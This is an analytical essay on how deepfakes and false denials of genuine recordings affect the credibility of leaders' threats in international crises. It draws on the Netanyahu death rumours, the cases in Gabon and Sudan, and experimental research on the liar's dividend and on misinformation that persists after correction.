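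Real events then seemed to support the rumour. Two American envoys called off a visit to Israel, and Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting on 11 March. A video that appeared the same day, probably made with AI, showed a man who looked like him lying on a heap of rubble.

On 12 March Netanyahu gave his first press briefing since the attack on Iran. Users shared a blurry still from it in which part of his palm looked like a sixth finger. Extra fingers used to be a common fault in AI images, though Chopra (2026) points out in *What's real anymore?* that advanced generators have largely eliminated it. One post about the finger had nearly five million views. Fact-checkers soon established that Netanyahu had five fingers on each hand throughout the speech.

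Grok, the chatbot built into X, gave users the opposite answer. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, an article for the fact-checking organisation BOOM (Chowdhury, 2026), reports that on 13 March Grok replied that the hand "clearly shows six fingers" and called this a classic sign of AI. The earlier tests found that chatbots usually failed to recognise AI videos. Here a chatbot mistook a genuine video for AI, which seemed to confirm the rumour to people who were trying to check it.

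An account called "The Kremlin" added to the doubt by posting a fake screenshot in which the prime minister's office appeared to say that rumours about his status were unconfirmed and that it was trying to reach him.

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself ordering coffee at a café in Jerusalem. He joked about the rumours and held up both hands to show his fingers. Doubters objected that the coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Grok called this video a deepfake too, and one detection tool rated it "96.9 percent AI-generated".

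The evidence that the video was genuine was much stronger. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and its interior matched older images. The date on the screen was in 2026. GetReal Security, a detection company Hany Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI. Two researchers at Northwestern University obtained mixed results. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, passed the clip to three independent expert teams, and all three judged it very likely authentic. They attributed the odd pixels around the cup to the colour contrast between it and Netanyahu's jacket.

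The next day Netanyahu posted a video of himself meeting people outdoors. Viewers noticed that his ring vanished in some frames, probably because of video compression, and users attached a Community Note calling the footage fake. On 17 March he appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said the president had asked him to check that Netanyahu was all right. "Yes, Mike. Yes, I'm alive," Netanyahu replied. Some users then compared the shape of his ears with that in older photographs.

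It is unclear how many people remained unconvinced. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count would also include posts that quoted the rumour to reject it. People convinced by the café video had little reason to post about it. The evidence supports the claim that a vocal group of users kept finding new objections. This is narrower than Chowdhury's claim that none of the videos were enough and that the internet had already made up its mind.

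Tal Hagin, an analyst of information warfare, told Chowdhury that such users start with a conclusion and look for evidence to fit it. When someone disproves one detail, they move on to another. More video doesn't help much, because every clip contains new frames to search for faults. Hagin asks for stronger proof when a claim is less plausible. Showing that a video on a government's official account is fake takes much more evidence than showing the same of an anonymous clip on TikTok.

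Iran's view of whether Netanyahu was alive mattered more for crisis stability than that of social media users. On 15 March Iran's state news agency reported that the Revolutionary Guards had vowed to kill him if he was still alive. That condition might have reflected real uncertainty, or it might have been a taunt, since the rumour of his death was useful to Iran and an outlet linked to the Guards had helped to start it. Either way, the vow does not suggest that Iran was planning on the assumption that he was dead.

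### Leaders out of sight in Gabon and Sudan

People doubted genuine videos of leaders even before the current generation of AI tools. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke on 24 October 2018, according to Mail & Guardian's *Bongo speaks for first time after stroke* (2019), and then spent months abroad. His government released only a few pictures and a silent video, and did not disclose the stroke until 9 December. On 31 December it released a New Year's address that Bongo had recorded in Morocco.

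Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that critics noticed Bongo blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average, and that his speech differed from older recordings. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had twice run against him, called the video a deepfake. A week after the address, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as one of their reasons.

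The plotters' own statement suggests that disbelief in Bongo's address did not help cause the attempted coup in Gabon, although writers on deepfakes often say it did. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves*, for example, links the attempt to the suspicion of a deepfake. DW quotes the plotters' leader as saying that the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job. In a longer extract in Internet Without Borders' *Gabon*, the plotters condemn those who were putting on show a patient "deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties".

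The plotters therefore seem to have accepted that the man in the video was Bongo and concluded that he was too ill to govern. The activist Marc Ona Essangui, another critic of the government, also thought that the video was real and that a stroke could explain the differences. Later forensic analysis found no sign of alteration. The video probably hurt Bongo because it was genuine and showed how ill he was.

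The case is better evidence of how hard it can be to settle such a dispute. Mother Jones consulted specialists more than two months after the broadcast. Farid thought something looked wrong, while the detection firm Deeptrace Labs did not believe the video was a deepfake, but neither could be certain.

The evidence of disbelief is stronger in Sudan. Since April 2023 the Sudanese army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) describes how the army's supporters claimed early in the war that Hemedti was dead and that AI had generated all the footage of him alive. Other versions of the story involved a twin or a humanoid robot. Well-known politicians repeated the claim of his death, although deepfake detection did not support it.

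Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later surveyed people about the rumour. Among 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti after his supposed death, 52.6 per cent believed it was real, and the other 47.4 per cent distrusted it or were unsure. If challengers in the illustration dismissed genuine threats at that rate, war would occur in about 27 per cent of crises. But the survey figure includes people who were undecided, and none of the respondents had to make a military decision based on their answer.

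Mohamed attributes much of the doubt to what people wanted to be true. A third of the survey's 557 respondents had felt happy at the news of Hemedti's death. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found a similar bias among American voters, who often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the clips showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. A government that hopes to take what it wants without much of a fight likewise has a motive to think that its rival's warning is fake.

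Viewers also judge a video by how plausible its content seems. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that 89 per cent of participants in the same research recognised a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21 per cent recognised one of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about tax. Judging by plausibility is a sensible way to catch fakes, but it could lead people to reject a genuine statement that is out of character. A usually conciliatory leader who issues an ultimatum might be especially likely to be disbelieved, and rivals are also most likely to misjudge the resolve of such a leader.

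Netanyahu, Bongo and Hemedti were all out of public view when the doubts arose, and all had opponents ready to believe the worst. Wartime leaders hiding from air strikes are likely to be in the same position just when their warnings matter most. However, these disputes were about whether the men were alive and well. There is no public record of a government ignoring a genuine ultimatum because it thought the recording was fake.

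### What a successful denial would do

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. For a leader who has backed down, this benefit depends on how likely the denial is to work.

Suppose the full penalty for retreat is 16 and a leader who retreats has a 3-in-8 chance of convincing the public that the threat was fabricated. The expected penalty is then 16 × 5/8 = 10. At that penalty, as in the earlier table, unresolved defenders start to bluff and war occurs in 20 per cent of crises instead of 16 per cent.

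With a full penalty of 16, bluffing becomes worthwhile for a leader once the chance of a successful denial exceeds one in sixteen, because the expected penalty then falls below 15. With a full penalty of 30, the chance would have to exceed one half. The public may also punish a leader it catches lying. If a failed denial raised the penalty from 16 to 24, and the chance of failure were 5/8, the expected penalty would be 24 × 5/8 = 15, and bluffing would no longer be worthwhile.

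Denial and disbelief together can do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. If leaders could deny threats with a 3-in-8 chance of success and challengers also dismissed a quarter of all threats, war would occur in 22 per cent of crises, the same as with disbelief alone. Bluffers could more easily escape punishment, but their threats would work too rarely to be worth making.

The chance that a denial works depends on how common people think fakes are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses this as a calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let *g* be the share of recordings of a certain kind that people think are genuine, *s* the chance that a check catches a fake, and *e* the chance that it wrongly flags a genuine recording. If a recording passes the check, the probability that it is genuine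 is

*g*(1 − *e*)/[*g*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *g*)(1 − *s*)].

A liar can exploit the doubt that remains when a recording looks genuine. Suppose that viewers detect 72 per cent of fakes (*s* = 0.72) and wrongly judge 21 per cent of genuine recordings to be fake (*e* = 0.21), as in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*. If they think that one recording in ten is fake, their doubt about one that looks genuine is about 4 per cent. If they think half are fake, it is 26 per cent. It reaches 3 in 8 (37.5 per cent) only when they think that about 63 per cent are fake.

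Whether people believe a genuine recording depends on how common they think fakes are among recordings of the same kind. Someone who assumes that most anonymous war footage is fake may still think that hardly any live presidential addresses are. AFP's fact-checkers debunked more than 500 false claims in the first month or so of the Iran war, and Chopra reports that between a fifth and a quarter of these involved AI. That share covers only claims already shown to be false, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a speech on an official channel is to be fake.

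### Experiments on politicians who cry fake

The main experimental evidence comes from the United States. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno 2024) reports five survey experiments with 15,287 adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Respondents learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some read about it, and in two of the studies others watched a video.

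The politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was misleading or that the video was a deepfake. In one version, the politician stressed how hard it had become to know what was true. In another, the politician blamed opponents and appealed to supporters. The table shows how much each claim raised support in standard deviations, a measure of how widely respondents' ratings varied. Political psychologists usually regard 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

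| Evidence of the scandal | Alternative response | Gain from "nobody knows what is true" | Gain from "my opponents did this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, four studies combined | Silence | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | Silence | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Video, November 2022 | Silence | No significant gain | 0.14 |
| Text, October 2021 | Apology | 0.10 | Not tested |
| Text, October 2021 | Plain denial | 0.06, not significant | Not tested |

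In the first study, false claims against written reports reduced the share of respondents who said they would not support the politician from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Supporters of the politician's party responded most strongly to attacks on opponents, but independents and supporters of the other party also became more favourable towards the politician.

Three of the four tests with video found no significant gain. The exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22 per cent in the first study to 8 per cent in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which of these differences, if either, explained the result.

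A false claim that a story was misinformation was also not significantly more effective than a plain denial. AI may therefore have given liars a new excuse without making their lies more successful. However, plain denials may have become more believable now that people know about fakes, and the experiment could not test this.

*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) did find that politicians can benefit from calling a genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany, most of them students, watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They were asked to imagine seeing the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, and then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

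Participants rated the politicians' leadership ability much higher after the false claim than after the apology. On a seven-point scale, the scores were 4.39 versus 2.97 for one politician and 4.07 versus 3.01 for the other. The false claim also made participants more inclined to think the video had been manipulated, although for one politician the average answer was still close to "undecided".

This result is hard to interpret because lying was compared with apologizing, and an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. The gap in ratings could therefore reflect the harm done by confessing as well as the benefit of lying, and there was no group in which the politician stayed silent to help separate the two. The additional suspicion of manipulation accounted for only about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points), and the harm done by confessing is an obvious candidate for explaining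 the rest.

Schiff and colleagues also found that the false claim was better than an apology, in their case for scandals reported in text. The two sets of results are compatible, because calling a video fake may be better for a politician than confessing but little better than saying nothing.

The finding that denial seldom works against video is probably the most likely to be out of date. There seems to be no later replication, and both studies' data predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026. The reaction to Netanyahu's café video suggests that many people are now quick to doubt genuine footage. But those people were doubting a foreign leader's account of himself, whereas the liar's dividend depends on people believing a leader over a recording.

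Independent checking may limit the benefit of a false claim. In their second study, Schiff and colleagues found that such a claim produced a gain of only 0.08 standard deviations, which disappeared when respondents also read a fact-check rejecting it. They warn that their surveys may overstate real effects, because respondents saw the politician's reply almost immediately after the scandal.

### From scandals to threats

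A scandal usually involves a remark that the politician did not want the public to hear, whereas a leader who makes a threat wants the rival to hear and believe it. The leader therefore has good reason to make the threat live in front of reporters, repeat it, and have ministers and ambassadors confirm it. These steps make the threat harder to deny later, because a leader who called it a deepfake would have to explain why journalists in the room reported it and why ministers spent weeks defending it.

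Timing also makes it harder for a leader to benefit from disowning a genuine threat. A politician facing a scandal can deny it within the hour, but a leader who disowns a threat that quickly can no longer use it to deter anyone. The denial becomes useful only after the leader has retreated, and by then the statement has stood unchallenged by the leader throughout the crisis.

Leaders could instead make threats in a form they can easily deny, such as an unattributed recording. The bargaining model suggests that this would seldom work. Suppose a live speech carries the full penalty of 16 and a leaked recording an expected penalty of 10. A resolved leader plans to fight and so gains nothing from being able to deny the threat later. That leader will choose the live speech because it is more convincing. The penalty of 16 is too high for an unresolved leader to do the same. Challengers would then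 infer that a leader who uses a leaked recording is probably bluffing.

As long as leaders can make some threats that nobody could plausibly deny, those threats can remain credible even if recordings in general do not. This argument is weaker in practice because leaders like to leave themselves loopholes, and even a resolved leader may avoid a public ultimatum for fear of provoking the rival. A leader in a bunker may also be unable to give a live speech.

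A leader's denial is also most likely to convince party loyalists, many of whom would not have punished the leader anyway. The opposition has a strong incentive to replay the threat. A denial reduces the penalty mainly if it convinces people without strong loyalty to either side.

### Which commitments stay deniable

Leaked audio is easier to disown than a speech, because the public did not witness the conversation and has no picture to check. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", even though experts had confirmed they were authentic. A leader recorded promising a rival not to intervene could make the same claim if the audio leaked.

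Such denials do not always succeed. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording in which he and two others discussed the country's 2018 revolution and its political leaders. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's statement on X and found that 91.4 per cent rejected his claim and 1.9 per cent accepted it. Popular comments are not a representative sample of the public.

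The reasons people gave suggest that the result might be different now. The most common was that AI at the time could not have produced the recording's overlapping voices, inside jokes and background navigation device. That argument is much weaker since 2023. Other commenters distrusted Ardol because of his record, or mocked the idea that anyone would bother to fake him. Those objections would still apply to an unpopular politician, but a head of government is an obvious target for forgers.

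Voice cloning makes private assurances easier to deny. When one leader tells another by telephone that an attack will stop at a certain line, the leader's domestic public doesn't hear the promise and can't punish the leader for breaking it. A rival that recorded the call used to have some protection, because it could publish the recording. Now the leader can say that someone cloned the voice.

When a leader can deny having given an assurance, the rival still knows what it heard but has less chance of proving a breach to allies or to the leader's own public. The leader therefore risks less by breaking the assurance, which weakens the promise of restraint that an effective threat also needs. Governments often have reasons to give such promises in private, and cannot then strengthen them by repeating them on television.

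Leaders could disown their subordinates' remarks long before AI. If a general threatens to bomb a neighbour's ports, the president can say that the general spoke without authorization. Calling the recording fake also protects the general, but it invites a forensic dispute that the older excuse avoids, so it may add little to what leaders could already do.

A denial can be useful even if hardly anyone believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns trials at the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who faces a video of an unlawful order and says the audio is cloned. The claim may fail, but it can delay the proceedings and force the court to hear competing experts. A leader who has retreated may also gain from delay, if the public loses interest before the experts agree.

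Leaders can also deny the event that was supposed to trigger their threat. Politicians were dismissing evidence as fake before deepfakes were common. In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said some images of police violence in Catalonia were "fake photos". Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, tried to discredit an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". During the Iran war, President Trump wrote that images of burning buildings and ships were AI-generated fakes. Many false images were circulating, which makes such a sweeping denial more plausible.

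A leader who has made a convincing threat can more easily deny the event that triggers it than disown the threat itself. For example, a leader might promise, live and repeatedly, to send troops if a rival's army crosses a river. If the army crosses and the leader does not want to fight, the leader can stand by the promise and say that the footage of the crossing is fake.

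## False beliefs that survive correction

False information, including a forgery, can keep affecting people's judgement after they learn that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* lists memory, reasoning and decisions among the things misinformation can distort.

Suppose a fake video shows a rival's soldiers shooting prisoners, and fact-checkers expose it the next day. Some viewers never see the fact-check, and others see it but think the fact-checkers are lying. A few agree that the video is fake, yet remain more inclined to believe that the rival's soldiers murder prisoners than if they had never watched it. Only this last group shows the continued influence effect. A government can repeat the correction to reach people who missed it, and may persuade people who distrust the fact-checkers through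 a messenger they trust, but neither measure helps with people who already accept the correction.

### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert described the classic experiment in *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992) and published a fuller account in 1994. They gave 64 University of Michigan students 13 short reports about a warehouse fire, adapted from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. The students read at their own pace but could not turn back.

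Two groups read in the fifth report that a storage closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A police investigator later wrote that the closet had been empty. One group read this correction in the sixth report and the other in the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

The students then wrote a summary, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Ten of the questions required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse a claim. Both corrected groups mentioned the paint and gas more often than the control group did, and gave more answers that assumed careless storage.

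Students who read the correction right after the false report relied on that report as much as students who read the correction later. This counts against the explanation that people draw conclusions before the correction arrives and then fail to undo them all. Students who were corrected immediately had little time to draw any, so they must have used the paint and gas in their reasoning after reading that there were none.

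One possible reason is that retrieval fails, so a question about the fire brings to mind the paint but not the correction. *Debunking health myths on the internet* describes true and false versions as coexisting in memory and competing for attention. *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation* (McIlhiney, Gignac and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between updating a memory and suppressing the outdated part of it, either of which might go wrong.

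People can remember a label well when asked about it. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people labelled videos of President Biden, some genuine and some deepfakes. Participants later recalled 93.8 per cent of the deepfakes and 84.2 per cent of the genuine videos correctly. Forgetting the label is therefore unlikely to explain much of a deepfake's short-term influence. But someone who remembers the label when asked may still not think of it while judging something else.

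The other main explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in people's mental account of what happened and why. If the correction removes the cause, they may prefer a false explanation to none. In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert found that people kept using discredited information when it supplied a cause, but not when the story mentioned the same content only in passing.

The gap explanation predicts that if a forged recording blames the wrong party for a real missile strike on a school, belief in it will be harder to dislodge than belief in a wholly invented massacre. Once the massacre is exposed as an invention, there is nothing left to explain, because nobody died. But the school was hit, so exposing the recording leaves open the question of who fired the missile. The comparison holds at least until investigators can name the true culprit, which they often cannot do in the first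 days of a crisis.

### How much a correction leaves behind

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, differ widely in their estimates of how much false information still influences people after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. They found that a tiny effect remained after correction, a correlation of 0.05 (the maximum is 1), or about a tenth of a standard deviation. An earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking*, covered 6,878 people and put the remaining effect at between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, at least seven times as large.

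Because these estimates vary so widely, their average is a poor guide to any particular forgery. How well a correction works seems to depend heavily on the type of claim. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, measured how strongly corrections reduced belief in false claims. The correlation was 0.48 for claims that researchers had made up, but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation and 0.15 for political topics, the kinds of material that most resemble a forgery in a crisis.

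Researchers still disagree about whether corrections work at all in some fields. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) restate their finding that attempts to debunk false claims about science do not succeed on average, which Butler and colleagues dispute. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* concludes that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them.

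Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections are less effective if the false claim came from a credible source, if people heard it several times, or if the correction came late. All of this can happen in a crisis, as it did when Indian newspapers reported a fake Pakistani admission of aircraft losses as fact. Corrections work better when they fit the audience's worldview and when they come from whoever spread the false claim. A retraction by the newspapers should therefore do more good than a denial from Pakistan.

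### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

Most of this research used written claims, but in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested deepfakes in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

The first two experiments in Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, with Americans in 2022 and 2023, used a one-minute video of a fictional local official, John Carter, who seemed unaware of being filmed in a bar. Carter admits taking a bribe and, according to the transcript, adds that he is fairly sure the police can't prove it. Clark and Lewandowsky filmed an actor and swapped in another actor's face. For the control group, they drowned out the incriminating words with slot machine noise.

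The third experiment, with British participants in 2024, used an AI-generated video of Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer. In it, she apologises to her followers, seriously but without tears, because someone saw her eating a burger.

Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", and explained their answer. The table shows the main results.

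| Experiment | Video | Warning | Mean guilt rating | Thought the person guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confession inaudible | None | −0.40 | 12.0% |
| 1 | Deepfake | Specific | 0.87 | 53.3% |
| 2 | Confession inaudible | None | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| 2 | Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| 2 | Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| 2 | Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| 3 | Genuine | None | 2.00 | 83.3% |
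| 3 | Deepfake | Specific | 1.04 | 56.0% |

In the second experiment, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points when it carried no warning (from −0.29 to 2.14) and by 0.91 points when it carried the specific warning. The specific warning therefore removed about 63 per cent of the video's effect. In the first experiment, the labelled deepfake also made people think Carter was less suitable for public office.

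Some participants may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who agreed that the video was fake (52 people in the first experiment, 47 in the second and 30 in the third). Their mean guilt ratings were 0.87, 0.43 and 0.67, and about half (54, 45 and 50 per cent) still cited the video as a reason for thinking the person guilty. In the first two experiments, their ratings were significantly higher than the control group's. The third had no control group, so the comparison is with the neutral answer of 0.

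This is the most direct evidence that a deepfake can influence people who know it is fake, but it has weaknesses. Participants were judging a fictional person in a fictional deepfake. Some may have assumed that the story was about a corrupt official and answered accordingly, as a film audience would. Clark and Lewandowsky saw no sign of this in the participants' written explanations but could not rule it out. The people who "accepted" the warning also seem to include some who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was fake. Someone only half convinced that the video is fake has reason to give the confession some weight.

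The warnings also came before the video, whereas fact-checkers usually expose a forgery after people have watched it. It is hard to say whether a warning beforehand or a correction afterward would leave more of the video's influence in place. Walter and Murphy found that rebuttals had more effect than forewarnings (correlations of 0.38 and 0.16), but a public that has believed in an atrocity for a day may have become angry before the correction arrives.

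*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash that had badly injured a woman. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning reduced the clip's effect, but participants who read it still thought the politician was guiltier than people who had not seen the clip did.

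In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even the warning and the fraud convictions together removed only about half of the clip's effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants had no other suspect, so discarding the accusation would have left a gap in their understanding of what happened. But the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", so careful readers may have thought it could still be true.

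Unexpectedly, British participants found the witness more believable when the AI voice had an Indian accent than when it had a British one. Spearing and colleagues think people may miss flaws in an accent they know less well. If so, a rival's public may be slower to notice a fake of a foreign leader than the leader's own people. The fake Pakistani spokesman's Urdu, for example, sounded wrong to a Pakistani listener.

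### Reputations after a fact-check

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues in *Communication Research*, reports an experiment that avoids the problem of fictional characters by using real politicians. Petrova (2026) describes the method and results in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

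Hameleers and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. Some Americans watched a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Some Dutch participants watched one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme speech against immigration. Others watched genuine speeches.

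Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine videos, but the deepfakes still lowered their opinion of both politicians. A fact-check immediately afterwards made people even less likely to believe the footage, yet did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage was greatest among people who had liked the politician beforehand, and it had mostly faded by the end of the week.

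Other evidence suggests that corrections can restore a person's reputation. *Did he or didn't he?* pooled three experiments on retracted misinformation about people and found no conclusive evidence that the misinformation still affected how likeable they seemed. Adding an earlier experiment gave an estimated effect of 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. Fact-checks have also sometimes eliminated the harm from fake scandal videos.

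Spearing and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from these findings because they used an accusation about a single incident, whereas research on impressions of people has typically used several descriptions of someone's behaviour. If so, a forged insult should have less influence after correction than forged evidence of who carried out a real attack.

### How leftover anger could constrain a leader

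A forged atrocity or insult might therefore put pressure on a leader even after its exposure. The argument has four steps:

1. The forgery makes a public angry with the rival.
2. A correction convinces people that it was fake but leaves some of the anger.
3. The remaining anger makes restraint more costly for their leader.
4. Some leaders escalate who would otherwise have held back.

The bargaining model shows how much anger this would take. Suppose that a cautious challenger values the prize at 10, would lose 15 from war and has an even chance of winning. Attacking brings it 10 if the defender gives way and 5 − 15 = −10 on average if the defender fights. As before, let *μ* be the chance that the defender will fight and *d* the cost that an angry public imposes on the challenger's leader for doing nothing. The challenger attacks when

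10 − 20*μ* > −*d*, which is the same as *μ* < 0.5 + *d*/20.

If the public is calm, the challenger attacks only when it puts the chance of a fight below 50 per cent. A forgery that sets *d*, the political penalty for doing nothing, at 6 raises that threshold to 80 per cent. If exposing the forgery removes 63 per cent of its effect, as the specific warning did for Clark and Lewandowsky's second group of participants, *d* falls to about 2.2 and the threshold to 61 per cent. Exposure removes most of the danger, but a challenger that sees a 55 per cent chance of a fight would still attack, whereas it would have held back without the forgery. The 63 per cent comes from guilt ratings, so the proportion for political penalties could be very different.

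Anger that remains after a reported atrocity is exposed as a forgery makes it harder for a leader to back down, whereas successfully denying a genuine threat makes it easier.

In the earlier illustration with an audience cost of 10, war occurs in 20 per cent of crises and bluffers retreat in another 20 per cent. If forged evidence of an atrocity appears after the threat, public anger might add more than 10 to the cost of retreat, even after people know the evidence is fake. Retreat would then cost bluffers more than the 20 they would lose by fighting, so they would fight, and war would occur in 40 per cent of crises.

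That is a lot of leftover anger, since it has to exceed the original audience cost. The calculation also assumes that challengers don't notice the anger. Cautious challengers may hold back if they can see that the defender's public would not tolerate a retreat, much as Chinese nationalism may have helped to deter the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal. Anger is therefore most dangerous when it grows too late for the challenger to take it into account.

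### Whether each step holds

A convincing atrocity video may not make people much angrier if they are angry already. In the American and Dutch experiment, people who disliked the politician beforehand hardly changed their opinion, because it was already so low. A fake insult may similarly add little when it appears to come from a hated enemy, but it could do more damage between states whose publics are on fairly good terms.

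Hostility makes people readier to believe the worst. *Information battleground* reports a survey experiment conducted in Ukraine in 2020, before the full-scale Russian invasion. Ukrainians who perceived more conflict with Russia were more likely to believe and share false negative stories about Russia, and less likely to believe and share false stories about the European Union. Distance may also matter. *Seeing is disbelieving* combined surveys with records of air strikes in Iraq and found that people close to the events were better at recognizing falsehoods. In a crisis between states, most people are far from the border and so may be easier to mislead.

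The deepfake experiments support the second step less than they might seem to, because they measured judgements of guilt or character, and nobody has shown that anger behaves the same way. They may also understate the problem in one respect, because the first government to deny an atrocity is usually the one accused of it, and an angry public has little reason to believe that government. People who reject the denial are not showing the continued influence effect, but their leader also has to deal with their anger.

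Few studies follow people for long. The reputational damage in the American and Dutch experiment faded within a week, but a crisis can be shorter than that. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 lasted only four days. Corrections can also fade. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports an experiment in which the effect of a correction was much weaker after a delay than immediately. The false claims also lost influence over time, so delay does not necessarily favour the forger.

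Evidence for the third step is mixed, because a change in beliefs often leaves political attitudes as they were. The Pelosi deepfake hurt her reputation without making people more sympathetic to the riot. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (Porter, Scott and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks of pro-Kremlin claims in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine in late 2022. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs, mainly in Russia and Ukraine, but did not change which side people supported. Support for a war may persist after people stop believing the false claims that produced it, or the claims may never have had much effect on that support.

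Surveys from the Iraq war have the same ambiguity. Nyhan and Reifler cite a 2003 study finding that, after the American invasion, people who believed Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction were much more likely to support President Bush. The belief may have increased their support, or they may have believed in the weapons because they supported Bush.

The experiment that comes closest to testing retaliation is about violence within countries. In *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui (2024) interviewed 1,800 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and 1,500 in Pakistan's Punjab province. Participants listened to realistic news reports about mobs that had attacked someone, often from a religious minority, because of a rumour. Some reports added that journalists had investigated the rumour and found it baseless.

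This correction reduced support for the violence by 8 to 10 per cent in India and by 17 to 19 per cent in Pakistan. It reduced support even among people who distrusted the other community. But it did not change support for the mob when the rumour was about beef smuggling in India, the most politically charged of the accusations.

These results are encouraging for crisis stability because they show that exposing a falsehood can reduce support for violence. But the experiment compared people who heard a correction with people who heard only the rumour. Without a group that heard no rumour, it cannot show how much of the remaining support for violence was due to the rumour. Forgiving a mob is also different from backing a missile strike, which could bring retaliation against the respondent's own city.

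As for the fourth step, a leader who wants to avoid war can use the exposure of a forgery as an argument for restraint. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, presidents who cited new information when they backed down suffered no penalty. Proof that an atrocity never happened is especially persuasive new information. To push the leader into war, leftover anger would have to outweigh that proof, and there is no known crisis in which it did.

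### An experiment on retaliation

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an exposed forgery increases support for attacking another state. An experiment could give all participants the same account of a crisis and show half of them a forged atrocity video, followed by a clear correction. Within each half, some participants would read that the leader retaliated and the rest that the leader held back, and all would then say whether they approved of the leader.

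The key measure is the penalty for restraint, which is how much less popular a leader is after holding back than after retaliating. Suppose the penalty is 5 points among people who didn't see the video and 15 points among people who saw both the video and its correction. The forgery has then added 10 points to the penalty despite being corrected. Including a third group that saw the video without a correction would show how much of the video's original effect the correction removed.

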